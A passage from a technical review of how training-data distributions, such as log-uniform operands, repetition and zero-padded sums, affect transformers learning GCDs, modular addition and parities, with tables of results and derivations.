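Charton's appendix combines the primes with a different formula, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15. Both values are far from his measurements, and the formula appears to be a mistake. The direct sum supports his rules better than the figures he printed. The sum is too high for base 210 because the network has not learned higher prime powers such as 8 and 27. Counting only the prime powers for which divisibility can be determined from the last two digits gives 95.3%.

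A network that answers 1 for every pair scores 61%. If it also correctly predicts GCDs that are powers of 2, it scores 81%, and adding the powers of 3 and 5 raises the score to 95%. All other GCDs together make up only 5% of pairs, so a network that follows these rules can be wrong on most GCDs up to 100 and still have a high score.

### More small operands

In base 10, training on log-uniform operands raised the number of correct GCDs from 13 to 48, and accuracy on the natural test from 84.7% to 97.6%. The test was unchanged, so most of its pairs were of a kind that is rare in log-uniform training. Across all the bases Charton tried, accuracy was between 94% and 99%, compared with 61% to 97% for uniform operands.

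More training on uniform operands does not seem to close the gap with log-uniform operands. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, trained base 1000 networks on about a billion uniform pairs and got an average of 27 correct GCDs. Charton's best base 1000 network reached 71 after training on 300 million log-uniform pairs.

The networks trained on log-uniform operands still answered with the largest learned GCD that divides the true one, but they learned more primes. In base 10, the network had learned 1, 2, 4 and 5 by epoch 3, added 3 and 8 by epoch 25 and 7 and 9 by epoch 220, and learned 11 by epoch 750. Extending the accuracy formula to all primes up to 11 gives 97.8%, close to the measured 97.6%. In base 1024, the networks learned every prime up to 23. Most of their errors were on the 16 primes from 29 to 97, for which they answered 1, and on small multiples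 of those primes.

Charton also found this effect in LSTMs and gated recurrent units, two similar designs that are older than transformers. In base 10, these models predicted 15 GCDs correctly when trained on uniform operands, and between 30 and 45 when trained on log-uniform operands.

The next table gives the number of correct GCDs for six combinations of sampling rules, with accuracy on the natural test in brackets where Charton lists it. "Natural" outcomes are whatever GCDs the sampled operands produce. Each entry is the best result from several networks, except the 17 and the 95 for uniform operands with uniform outcomes, which come from runs Charton describes individually. Training lengths differ, so small differences between entries mean little.

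| Operands | Outcomes | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 1000 | Highest in any base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural | 7 (81.6%) | 13 (84.7%) | 27 (94.7%) | 22 | 38 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 7 | 14 | 36 | 31 | 62 |
| Log-uniform | Natural | 25 (94.4%) | 48 (97.6%) | 56 (98.2%) | 71 (99.1%) | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 17 (16.5%) | 65 (94.3%) | 72 (95.8%) | 91 (97.9%) | 91 |
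| Uniform | Uniform | – | 17 | – | 95 | 99 |
| Log-uniform | Uniform | – | – | – | 94 | 95 |

### Changing how often each divisor occurs

To control the outcomes, Charton's program draws the GCD first, as it does for the stratified test. For log-uniform outcomes, it picks each GCD $k$ from 1 to 100 with probability proportional to $1/k$. Pairs with a GCD of 1 then make up 19% of the training pairs instead of 61%, and the share with a GCD of 50 rises from 0.02% to 0.4%.

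With uniform operands, the benefit was uneven. Making 5% of the training pairs uniform in their GCD sped up learning in base 30, where the network reached 27 correct GCDs after 175 epochs instead of 660. The same change helped in none of the 17 larger bases Charton tried and lowered the number of correct GCDs in 11 of them. With fully log-uniform outcomes, networks in 9 of 35 bases learned new primes or prime powers that do not divide the base. In base 211, the network went from predicting only the GCD 1 correctly to predicting 18 GCDs correctly. Results worsened in several other bases, such as base 2023, where the number of correct GCDs fell from 16 to 11. In base 30, the network learned 29 and 31 before 7, which Charton calls counter-intuitive. Divisibility by 29 or 31 is easy to test from a number's digits in base 30, as divisibility by 9 or 11 is in base 10, so the network may have learned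 those tests.

Log-uniform operands and log-uniform outcomes worked best together. With every base of 1000 or more that Charton tested, models predicted 87 to 91 GCDs correctly, including every prime up to 53. Making the probability of outcome $k$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, a flatter distribution, raised the highest count to 92.

In base 10, adding log-uniform outcomes to log-uniform operands increased the number of GCDs learned from 48 to 65 but lowered accuracy on the natural test set from 97.6% to 94.3%. Learning more GCDs without doing worse on the others could only have raised accuracy, so the network must have made more mistakes on some common GCDs. In this case, the result supports matching the test distribution, because the training set gave less weight to the outcomes that dominate the test and the network did worse on them. Log-uniform operands, in contrast, improved both the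 number of GCDs learned and the accuracy.

Log-uniform outcomes did the most harm in base 2, where they cut accuracy from 94.4% to 16.5% and the number of correct GCDs from 25 to 17. Charton's explanation is that the network had too few examples to learn the GCD 1. This can only be part of the reason, because 1 was still the most common outcome in training, and networks in the other bases learned it from the same share of examples. Missing only the GCD 1 would still have allowed up to 39% accuracy, so the network must also have been wrong on other common GCDs.

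### What goes wrong with uniform outcomes

The next step is to make all 100 outcomes equally common. With uniform operands in base 10, the resulting network's natural accuracy fluctuated widely. It was 81% at epoch 266, 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268, while the number of correct GCDs stayed at about 14.

The cause is the way the network groups its inputs. A base 10 network that can check only for factors of 2 and 5 cannot tell a GCD of 1 from a GCD of 3, 7, 9 or 11. It puts all of these pairs into one class and gives them all the same answer. In the same way, pairs with a GCD of 2, 6, 14 or 18 form another class, and pairs with a GCD of 5, 15 or 35 form a third. The best single answer for a class is its most common member. For the class that contains 1, there are 40 possible GCDs up to 100, and how far 1 stands out among them depends on the sampling rule:

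| Outcomes in training | Share of the class with a GCD of 1 |
|---|---|
| Natural | 84% |
| Log-uniform | 40% |
| Uniform | 2.5% |

Answering 1 is clearly best with natural outcomes, but with uniform outcomes all 40 answers are equally good, so a network can do no better than give each a probability of 1/40. A tiny change in the weights then determines which answer is most probable. At epoch 266 the network answered 1 for this class and 2 for the class of 2. One epoch later it answered 11 or 19 for the first and 66 for the second. GCDs of 1 and 2 make up 76% of the natural test, which accounts for the drop of 75 percentage points. The count of correct GCDs barely moved because the network still got one member of nearly every class right. The training loss also stayed flat, as expected if the answers within a class are interchangeable.

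Networks using larger bases eventually got past this stage. A base 1000 network trained on uniform operands and outcomes could distinguish 14 classes by epoch 180. It then learned to test for divisibility by 11, later by 3 and then by 7, and its answers within a class began to vary. By epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, none more than 13% of the time. It then began to learn individual GCDs, starting with the largest, which belong to the smallest classes. By epoch 740, it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, but it was correct on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% with a GCD of 2 and 85% with a GCD of 3. Given how common these pairs are, its natural accuracy was at most 60%, about the same as always answering 1.

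A result in Charton's appendix complicates the case for small operands. When outcomes were uniform and training lasted 1,200 epochs, uniform operands led to more correct GCDs than log-uniform operands in 10 of 12 bases. The count reached 99 in four bases with uniform operands, but never exceeded 95 with log-uniform ones. The advantage of small operands thus depends on how the outcomes are distributed, at least when measured by the number of correct GCDs.

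### Charton's explanation and what it leaves open

Charton believes that log-uniform operands balance memorization and generalization. Uniform sampling almost never produces an easy problem such as the GCD of 6 and 9, whereas children at school master small cases, partly by heart, before they move on to large ones. A network trained on log-uniform operands can memorize the small cases, and he suggests this helps it with the hard ones. He compares this to a curriculum, except that the mix of problems never changes, so the network has no chance to forget the easy cases.

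The idea is plausible, but his experiments do not test it directly. Both of his test sets contain mostly large operands, so they do not show whether the networks memorised the small pairs. He also did not remove the smallest pairs from a log-uniform training set to see whether the gain disappeared, or compare the fixed mix with an actual curriculum.

Shorter inputs might help even if the network doesn't memorise whole problems. In base 1000, half of all log-uniform operands are below 1,000, so they take up a single token. Whether such an operand is divisible by 7 depends on that one token, and the network can learn this for each of the 999 tokens. With uniform operands, 99.9% have two or more tokens, so the network has to learn the divisibility of single tokens and how to combine them at the same time. This is a conjecture, but it would fit Charton's runs, where networks learned primes that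 do not divide the base much earlier with log-uniform operands.

Repetition may also be a factor, because small problems are the ones the network sees many times. In a log-uniform run, even the rarest pair with both operands below 100 appears well over a hundred times.

### The same sampling rules on other tasks

Africa and colleagues tried Charton's sampling rules on modular exponentiation, the remainder of $a^b$ divided by $c$, and tested on problems with uniformly distributed outcomes. Training on uniform operands gave 13.2% accuracy, and making the training outcomes uniform as well raised this to 28.1%. Log-uniform $a$ and $b$ gave 80.4% without adjusting the outcomes and 79.2% with uniform outcomes. They used a single random seed, so the last two figures are effectively equal, but the gap between 13% and 80% is too large to dismiss easily as noise.

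Their explanation for the gain, that log-uniform operands even out the outcomes, is doubtful. The divisor $c$ stays uniform, so large remainders remain rare, and their version of log-uniform sampling makes $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ common, which adds even more outcomes of 0 and 1. Their networks also learned in jumps similar to those of Charton's networks. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from 20% to 100%.

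In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained networks on a task they call the long Collatz step, and changing the training distribution did not bring the large improvement seen with GCDs. The step starts from an odd number $n$, replaces it by $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. For example, 7 goes to 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. Networks trained on odd numbers drawn uniformly up to $10^{12}$ reached 99.7% accuracy in the best bases.

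The errors on this task suggest a reason. In more than 90% of failures, the network did the right calculation but repeated one of the two steps the wrong number of times. The correct number of repetitions for each step depends on the last binary digits of $n$, and long runs are about as rare among small odd numbers as among large ones. Adding small operands therefore does not supply many more of the cases these networks get wrong.

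### Training on fewer examples, more often

Charton and Kempe studied repetition on its own, separating the total number of training examples a network sees from the number of different examples among them. When a program can generate unlimited data, researchers usually show each example once. Charton and Kempe tested repetition on GCDs in base 1000, on multiplication modulo 67 with operands up to one million, and on the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices. They used uniform training operands for the first two tasks and scored the GCD networks on a stratified test.

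For GCDs, these are the average numbers of correct answers up to 100 after about a billion training examples:

| Different examples | Average times each appears | Correct GCDs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 42 | 62 |
| 50 million | 21 | 60 |
| 100 million | 10 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 27 |

Training on too few examples also hurts performance. Networks trained on one million different examples stopped improving at 21 correct GCDs, and those trained on five million stopped at about 38, because they overfitted. Their loss kept falling on the training set but rose on the test set.

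The effect on modular multiplication was larger. After 600 million examples, none of the 30 networks trained on unlimited data had learned anything. They always answered 0, which is correct about 3% of the time. Of 25 networks that saw 50 million different examples 12 times each, 22 reached at least 50% accuracy and seven reached 99%. After two billion examples, 19 of the 30 networks trained on unlimited data still failed.

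The eigenvalue results are weaker evidence. None of the five networks with unlimited data learned the task, while four of the 30 with repeated data reached 99%. But if every network had the same 13% chance of success, all five would still fail about half the time. Charton's earlier failures with networks of this depth do also suggest that repetition helps.

### Two-set training

A small training set allows more repetition but leads to overfitting, while a large one reduces overfitting but allows less repetition. Charton and Kempe therefore combine the two. They pick $S$ examples at random and draw from these with probability $p$; otherwise they draw from the remaining examples. If there are $N$ different examples and training draws $T$ times, each example in the small set appears $pT/S$ times on average, and each of the others $(1-p)T/(N-S)$ times.

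For GCDs, the best setting drew a quarter of the training examples from a small set of 50,000 pairs. With 100 million different pairs and 600 million training examples, the networks saw each pair in the small set 3,000 times and each of the others 4.5 times. They got 69 GCDs right on average. Without a small set, the average was 27 according to the paper's text and 37 according to a figure caption, so the gain is large either way. When the rest of the data was unlimited, the small set raised the average from 25 to 67.

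For modular multiplication, the small set had to be larger and repeated less often. When networks saw 2.5 million examples 60 times each and drew the rest from unlimited data, 15 of 26 reached 99% accuracy, compared with none of 30 trained without a small set. For eigenvalues, nine of 105 networks trained with a small set exceeded 60% accuracy. All five trained without one failed, but with so few networks, the comparison adds little evidence that the small set helps.

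Each batch has to contain examples from both sets. When Charton and Kempe filled each batch from only one set, the number of correct GCDs never rose above 15, and no network learned modular multiplication. Periodically replacing the small set with new examples brought no improvement. An abrupt difference in frequency between the two sets is not essential, since a smooth range of frequencies gave up to 65 correct GCDs. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, did not remove the gain.

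Nobody has a full explanation for this. In the best GCD setting, a repeated pair comes up only once in 200,000 examples, and Charton and Kempe ask how a network can treat it differently from a new one. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) gives a partial answer based on a simplified model. A transformer often has to learn to use only a few of the tokens it reads, and in their model repetition speeds this up. Checking the last digits of two operands also requires using only a few tokens. It is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in the GCD networks.

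Results on language models are mixed. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes earlier work in which up to about four passes over the same text were as good as new text, and further passes helped less and less. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from repetition in fine-tuning, where a model already trained on general text learns from a smaller set of examples. A seven-billion-parameter model trained for 128 passes over 400 worked solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and science questions than one trained for a single pass over 51,200. Part of this gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed only 24% of them after a single pass and 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set.

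### Repetition compared with small operands

Two-set training and log-uniform sampling both make some pairs far more common than others, but only log-uniform sampling changes what kinds of problems the network sees. If $q(a,b)$ is the uniform distribution and $R$ is the small set, two-set training with unlimited data draws the pair $(a,b)$ with probability

$$p\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[(a,b)\in R]}{S} + (1-p)\,q(a,b),$$

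where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the pair is in $R$ and 0 otherwise. Because $R$ is itself a random sample from $q$, averaging over all possible choices of $R$ gives $q$ again. About 61% of the pairs in the small set have a GCD of 1, and about 81% have two six-digit operands, just as in the rest of the training data. The chance that a set of 50,000 contains even one pair with both operands below 100 is about one in 2,000. The gain from 25 to 67 correct GCDs therefore owes nothing to easy problems.

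This weakens Charton's original explanation without refuting it. Familiar examples seem to help with unfamiliar ones, as he proposed, but they do not have to be easy. So some of the benefit of log-uniform operands could come from how often small pairs repeat rather than from their size.

Charton and Kempe's attempts to choose a better small set allow a rough comparison. They tried four combinations of $S$ and $p$ for each kind of set, and the averages over those four are:

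| Pairs in the small set | Correct GCDs |
|---|---|
| Random | 64 |
| Both operands up to 1,000 | 64 |
| Log-uniform operands | 59 |
| Log-uniform operands and GCDs | 68 |

Small operands brought no advantage over random ones when both were repeated equally often. Charton and Kempe conclude that choosing the set has at best a marginal effect, which is fair for most of their choices but understates the effect of the last one. With that choice, the best setting reached 72.6 correct GCDs, compared with 69.4 for the best random set. The fastest network needed only 88 million examples to reach 60, compared with 373 million for the fastest network with a random set.

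Changing the distribution of the whole training set still helps more than repeating part of it. With log-uniform operands and outcomes throughout, Charton's best base 1000 network got 91 GCDs right after 300 million examples, half the number used to train the two-set networks. That run combined small operands, more frequent large GCDs and heavy repetition of the smallest pairs. Separating their effects would require a log-uniform run in which no pair appears more than a few times, so the smallest pairs would have to be dropped early in training.

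## The case for mixing easy and hard sums: modular addition

With greatest common divisors, the easiest training problems were also the ones networks saw most often, so it is hard to tell whether ease or repetition helped. Long modular sums separate the two better. The network receives $N$ terms, each an integer from 0 to $q-1$, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed modulus $q$:

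$$a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_N \bmod q.$$

Modulo 257, for example, the terms 100, 200 and 30 give 73.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained networks to add as many as 128 terms with moduli up to 974,269. Their paper first appeared in 2024, when the best earlier networks handled at most six terms and moduli up to 1,000. Their main change was to include training sums in which many terms are zero, although the test sums contain almost no zeros.

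### Why uniform terms almost never give an easy sum

A modular sum is easy if most of its terms are zero. It is also easier if the total wraps around the modulus only once or twice, and earlier work cited by Saxena and colleagues found that networks learn better from such sums. Uniform sampling produces almost no sums of either kind.

With 16 uniformly random terms modulo 257, each term is zero with probability 1/257, so about 94% of problems have no zeros and about 6% have exactly one. Only about one problem in 1.5 quadrillion has at least eight zeros. Before reduction, the sum averages 2,048, about eight times the modulus, and it is below 257 in only about one problem in 13 trillion. A training run of 100 million examples will almost certainly contain neither kind of easy problem, so the network has to learn from hard problems alone. Charton's GCD networks, by contrast, saw a handful of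 small pairs when trained on uniform operands.

### The sampling rule, the encoding and the loss

To build a training example, Saxena and colleagues first draw a number $n$ from 1 to $N$. They then draw $n$ terms, called free terms below, uniformly from 0 to $q-1$, fill the other $N-n$ places with zeros, and shuffle all $N$ terms.

They tried two rules for the number of zeros, $z = N-n$. One makes every number of zeros equally likely. The other, which worked better, favours few zeros but still produces some examples with many. The formula printed for it gives $z$ zeros a weight of $1/\sqrt{N-z+1}$, which favours many zeros and so contradicts the description in the text. It appears to be a misprint for

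$$f(z) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{z+1}}.$$

The paper also measures how far the training distribution is from the test distribution, reporting 25.2 for 16 terms modulo 257. The corrected formula gives that value, while the printed one would give about 47. With the corrected weights and 16 terms, about 15% of training examples have no added zeros, a third have at least eight, and about 4% have a single free term.

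The network does not read digits. An encoding taken from earlier work places each number $t$ on a circle, at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{q},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{q}\right).$$

On this circle, $q-1$ and 0 are neighbours, as they are in modular arithmetic, and adding numbers modulo $q$ means adding their angles. The network outputs a point $(x',y')$, whose angle gives the predicted number.

The usual loss would be the squared distance between this point and the correct one, $(x,y)$. That creates a trap on hard problems. The correct answers are spread evenly around the circle, so a network that has learned nothing has an average loss of $r^2+1$ if it always answers with a point at distance $r$ from the centre. It can halve its loss by moving from the circle to the centre, where its answers no longer have a direction. Saxena and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

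$$\ell = \alpha\left(r'^2 + \frac{1}{r'^2}\right) + (x-x')^2 + (y-y')^2, \qquad r'^2 = x'^2+y'^2,\quad \alpha = 10^{-4}.$$

The penalty is smallest on the circle and becomes infinite at the centre. Because $\alpha$ is so small, the penalty only keeps the output of a network that hasn't learned the task from getting closer to the centre than about 0.1.

### Results on long sums

All the networks were four-layer transformers that saw 10 million different examples about ten times each, which took around three hours on one graphics processor. The test was always 100,000 sums of uniformly drawn terms. These are the results modulo 257, where an answer counts as correct if it is off by at most 1 (the general rule is 0.5% of $q$):

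| Terms | Uniform terms | Every number of zeros equally likely | Few zeros favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 32 | 1.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| 128 | 1.3% | 92.7% | 96.1% |

Three of the 257 possible answers count as correct for each problem, so a random guess scores 1.2%. The networks trained on the test distribution learned nothing. All three columns used the same architecture, so the encoding cannot account for the difference. The penalty in the loss made little difference. Without it, networks trained on the distribution favouring few zeros scored 99.9% on 16 terms modulo 257, and 98.9% instead of 99.5% on 32 terms modulo 974,269. Larger moduli were hardly any harder, and accuracy was still 93.3% on 128 terms modulo 974,269.

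Uniform sampling is not hopeless at every length. In a separate comparison modulo 3,329, Saxena and colleagues looked for the settings that suited each rule best and counted the examples needed to reach 90% accuracy:

| Terms | Uniform terms | Few zeros favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 9 | 7.1 million | 0.45 million |
| 12 | 12.9 million | 0.95 million |
| 15 | 51.1 million | 1.3 million |
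| 18 | never | 1.75 million |

A network can thus learn to add 15 uniform terms, and the 1.2% for 16 terms may partly reflect training settings that suited the mixture better. But the training needed for uniform terms rises steeply with the number of terms. The paper describes the growth as exponential for uniform terms and linear for the mixture. Five lengths are too few to establish this, but the gap grew from a factor of about 8 to about 40.

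The networks did worse at multiplication. For this task, Saxena and colleagues gave each number its own token, because the circle suits addition, and counted answers within 1% of $q$ as correct. With 16 factors, accuracy was 100% modulo 97 and 98% modulo 257, but only 3% modulo 3,329, where guessing gives 2%. With 64 factors, accuracy modulo 257 fell to 65%. Adding up products of pairs was even harder, and with eight pairs the networks scored 78% modulo 97 and no better than chance modulo 257. One plausible reason is that multiplying modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents, and a network would have to learn the exponent of every number separately. Easy examples would then help the network add exponents, but not learn the 3,328 exponents needed for modulo 3,329.

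The mixture also helped on tasks other than modular addition. Accuracy on copying 256 symbols rose from 81% to 98% when training included shorter sequences. Another task was to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Networks trained only on full-length strings stayed at 50% accuracy, even with 32 bits, while those trained with the rule that favours hard examples reached 99.4% on 256 bits. Making every length equally likely worked up to 64 bits but failed at 128, so the proportions of easy and hard examples also matter.

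Cryptography motivated this work. In the Learning with Errors problem, a secret selects some of the terms in each row of numbers, and an attacker sees the rows and the slightly noisy sum of each row's selected terms modulo $q$. Saxena and colleagues recovered secrets that select six of 64 terms in 15% to 20% of runs, where earlier attacks had recovered secrets that select about three. However, they left out the noise, and without it ordinary linear algebra recovers the secret from enough rows. The penalty in the loss did matter here, since no run succeeded without it.

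### What biased inputs reveal about a parity

The clearest account of why easy examples help comes from parities, which are sums modulo 2. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, write each input as $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 0 or 1, so that the sum becomes a product. There are $d$ inputs, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them:

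$$\chi(x) = x_1x_2\cdots x_k.$$

The network is not told which $k$ inputs matter. Suppose each input is independent with mean $\mu$, so that $\mu = 0$ means $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely. To see whether the relevant input $x_1$ gives anything away, multiply it by the answer. Since $x_1^2 = 1$, it drops out and leaves $k-1$ factors with mean $\mu$ each. The covariance is therefore

$$\mathbb E[\chi\, x_1] - \mathbb E[\chi]\,\mathbb E[x_1] = \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1}.$$

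For an irrelevant input, the covariance is zero for any $\mu$. If the inputs are unbiased and $k$ is at least 2, it is also zero for each relevant input, so no single input provides any information about the answer. With $k = 5$ and $\mu = 0.98$, the covariance for each relevant input is 0.037, a correlation coefficient of about 0.43.

An example shows why. If 100 inputs have a mean of 0.98, on average one of them is $-1$. When exactly one is, the answer is $-1$ if that input is relevant and $+1$ if it isn't. In the first phase of training that Abbe and colleagues analyse, the expected gradient on each input's weight is proportional to this covariance. The weights on relevant inputs grow while the others stay near zero, and it is then much easier to learn the product of a few known inputs.

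*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that this benefit is computational. A modest number of unbiased examples is enough in principle to identify the parity, even if some of the answers are wrong. But researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can extract it from noisy unbiased data. Biased examples make a fast algorithm possible, and the parity it finds is also correct on unbiased inputs. The usual argument for matched training does not account for cases where the data determine the answer but training cannot find it.

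*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) extends this point to learning methods that can adapt to each training distribution. Even with such methods, some classes of functions can be learned from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution.

In theorems of this kind, a training distribution chosen to suit the function to be learned can encode that function. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a specially built network can then learn any function that a reasonably small circuit computes, by ignoring the labels and decoding the function from the frequencies of the inputs. They call this a form of cheating and then study distributions chosen without knowledge of the particular function. A rule that sets random terms to zero requires no such knowledge.

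### The same calculation for modular sums

A similar calculation works for any modulus. It is only an illustration, since Saxena and colleagues do not make this argument and a transformer does not learn by measuring correlations one at a time. Treat each term's point on the circle as a complex number, $u_j = e^{2\pi i a_j/q}$. Multiplying such numbers adds their angles, so the point for the correct answer is

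$$y = u_1u_2\cdots u_N.$$

The covariance between the answer and the first term is $\mathbb E[y\,\bar u_1] - \mathbb E[y]\,\mathbb E[\bar u_1]$, where the bar reverses the angle. In the product $y\,\bar u_1$, the first term cancels and the other $N-1$ remain. A uniformly sampled term is spread evenly around the circle, so it averages to zero. The covariance is therefore zero when sampling is uniform and there are at least two terms.

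Now let the number of free terms be uniform from 1 to $N$, with zeros elsewhere. A zero has the point 1 and leaves the product unchanged, so the average vanishes only if some term other than the first is free. It survives when the first term is the only free one. There is a single free term with probability $1/N$, and it is the first with probability $1/N$. The mean of $y$ is zero because every example has at least one free term, so

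$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,u_1) = \frac1N\cdot\frac1N = \frac{1}{N^2}.$$

For 16 terms this is only 0.0039, but the signal is concentrated in one sixteenth of the examples, where the answer is the free term.

The signal also grows as the network gets further. Suppose it can already add up some fixed set of $m$ terms. The answer correlates with that partial sum whenever all the free terms fall inside the set, and summing over the possible numbers of free terms gives

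$$\frac{m}{N(N-m+1)}.$$

For sums of 16 terms, the covariance rises from 0.004 when one term is included to 0.06 for eight, 0.15 for twelve and 0.47 for fifteen. Under uniform sampling, it is zero for up to fifteen terms and 1 for all sixteen, so a network that gets better at partial sums gets no training signal that it is improving until it includes every term.

Modular addition resembles the parity problem only partly. Abbe and colleagues' network has to find out which inputs matter, whereas in a plain modular sum they all do. In such a sum, an example with one free term shows how a term affects the answer. The Learning with Errors problem is closer to the parity case because the secret determines which terms count.

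Saxena and colleagues observed the order of learning that this picture suggests. As a network learned to add 64 terms, they scored it separately on sums with different numbers of nonzero terms. It mastered sums with few nonzero terms early and those with more in later epochs. This fits the idea that the network learns long sums by building on short ones, but it would probably learn easier problems first even if they didn't help it learn the hard ones.

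Their large moduli also help to separate the effect of easy examples from the effect of repetition. With 16 terms modulo 974,269, about 4% of the 100 million training examples have a single free term, so each value of that term appears only about four times, whereas the smallest pairs in Charton's log-uniform runs appeared thousands of times. The network still reached 99.7% accuracy. Modulo 257, it reached the same accuracy when every example was new, so it did not need to see whole examples repeated. Nearby numbers correspond to nearly the same point on the circle, so a network can learn about a value without seeing it, but it cannot be relying on a memorised list of frequent problems.

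### Easy sums or the shift itself

Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that the improvement comes from the shift in distribution and that the zeros themselves do not matter. When they replaced the zeros with an arbitrary constant $K$, such as 160 modulo 257 or 24,606 modulo 42,899, the networks did about as well. With 128 terms modulo 257, 97.9% of answers were off by at most 1% of $q$, compared with 98.2% when the filler was zero.

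The experiment shows that zero is not special, but it doesn't separate the effect of the shift from that of the easy sums. Filling places with $K$ leaves just as few free terms as filling them with zeros. Each filled place adds a fixed amount, so the network only has to count the filled places and correct for them. In the calculation above, the one surviving case is now rotated by a fixed angle, $N-1$ times the angle of $K$, but the covariance between the answer and a single term still has size $1/N^2$.

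The paper measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{a} P_{\text{train}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{train}}(a)}{P_{\text{test}}(a)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as training concentrates on problems that are rare in the test. Modulo 257, the values are:

| Terms | Uniform terms | Few zeros favoured | Every number of zeros equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
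| 16 | 0 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| 32 | 0 | 49.8 | 71.5 |
| 64 | 0 | 98.1 | 144.0 |
| 128 | 0 | 193.7 | 289.5 |

At each length, the middle divergence goes with the best accuracy. Saxena and colleagues infer that the divergence should be neither too low nor too high, but three rules per length are thin evidence for that. The pattern also doesn't hold across lengths, since a divergence of 193.7 with 128 terms gave higher accuracy than one of 144.0 with 64 terms. A simpler explanation for the difference between the two mixtures is that the better one contains more hard sums. With 128 terms, about 4.7% of its training examples have no added zeros, compared with 0.8% when every number of zeros is equally likely.

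One could test the two explanations against each other by choosing 53 of the 257 numbers at random and drawing all 16 terms uniformly from those 53. The divergence from the test distribution would again be about 25, but every term would vary and no sum would be easy. The covariance between the answer and a single term would be practically zero, at around $10^{-14}$. This training set should work about as well as the one with zeros if the shift itself helps, and fail if the benefit comes from easy sums. Saxena and colleagues did not run this experiment, and their results so far fit the easy-sums explanation at least as well as the shift explanation.

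*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on different proportions from the test can improve test performance, even without easy examples and even when the kinds of problem have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of test problems are of one kind and 10% of another, and the error on each kind is inversely proportional to the number of training examples of that kind. The best split of the training set is then 75% to 25%, which lowers the average error by a fifth compared with a 90% to 10% split. The rarer kind gets more than its 10% share because an extra example reduces the error more when there are few examples. By this reasoning, a kind of problem that never occurs in the test should get no training examples. The result therefore does not explain the benefit of sums with mostly zeros, which practically never occur in the test. Their value must lie in what they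 teach about other sums.

### A fixed mixture compared with a curriculum

If networks learn easy sums first, it seems natural to train them on those sums first. Researchers have long used length to order training examples in this way. Abbe and colleagues list *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) among earlier work that used the length of the input text as part of a curriculum.

Whether the order matters depends on how common the easy examples are. Abbe and colleagues mixed a share $\rho$ of biased inputs, which are mostly $+1$, with unbiased ones. Ordinary training draws every batch from this mixture, while their curriculum starts with only the biased examples and then switches to the full mixture. In ordinary training, the useful part of the average gradient shrinks as $\rho$ does, because unbiased examples contribute only noise. Abbe and colleagues prove that when $\rho$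 is at most about $d^{-4}$, a curriculum lets a two-layer network learn the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$, while a similar network without one needs at least about $d^2$. The theorems rely on simplifications, such as training one layer at a time and adding noise to the gradients.

Their experiments used a more ordinary network on a parity of five inputs out of 100. With fresh examples at every step, training with the curriculum took the same number of steps whatever the value of $\rho$, while training without it took more steps as easy examples became rarer. With a limited training set, the curriculum saved the most data at $\rho = 1\%$ but was harmful when half the examples were easy. It also hardly helped with a target function made up of a product of two inputs and a product of six.

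About a third of the 16-term examples in Saxena and colleagues' mixture are easy sums in which at least half the terms are zero, so a curriculum should have little to add. They tried several curricula that started with such sums, either for 1%, 3% or 10% of training or until the loss fell below a threshold. Modulo 257, the best curriculum matched the fixed mixture with 16 terms, at 99.7%. With 128 terms, it averaged 85.1% over eight runs, compared with 95.8% for the mixture, and its results varied far more (a reported spread of 10.3 points against 0.5). The gap was wider with the largest modulus, at 77.3% against 92.1%.

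Uniform sampling cannot supply sums that are half zeros, so the curriculum must have drawn on a mixture too. The comparison is therefore mostly about order, and it supports Medvedev and colleagues' view that the overall training distribution matters more than the sequence. They contrast their single biased distribution with earlier work on parities that moved from biased to uniform inputs. Work by Abbe and colleagues qualifies that view, because order does matter when easy examples are too rare to show up in a batch. This is seldom a problem for generated arithmetic, since the experimenter can generate more easy examples. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) likewise treats a single mixture as the simpler alternative to a staged procedure. It reports that, for noisy parities, varying the length of the training answers can itself make a hard task learnable.

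Easy inputs do not always help. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) studies a transformer that learns a parity from worked solutions, which show the intermediate products as well as the final answer. It finds that any shift away from uniform inputs makes training worse, even though biased inputs again reveal which inputs matter. This is probably because the worked steps already break the problem into small pieces, each of which the network can learn from unbiased data, so the bias introduces a mismatch without making the problem easier to learn.

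### Simple examples in reinforcement learning

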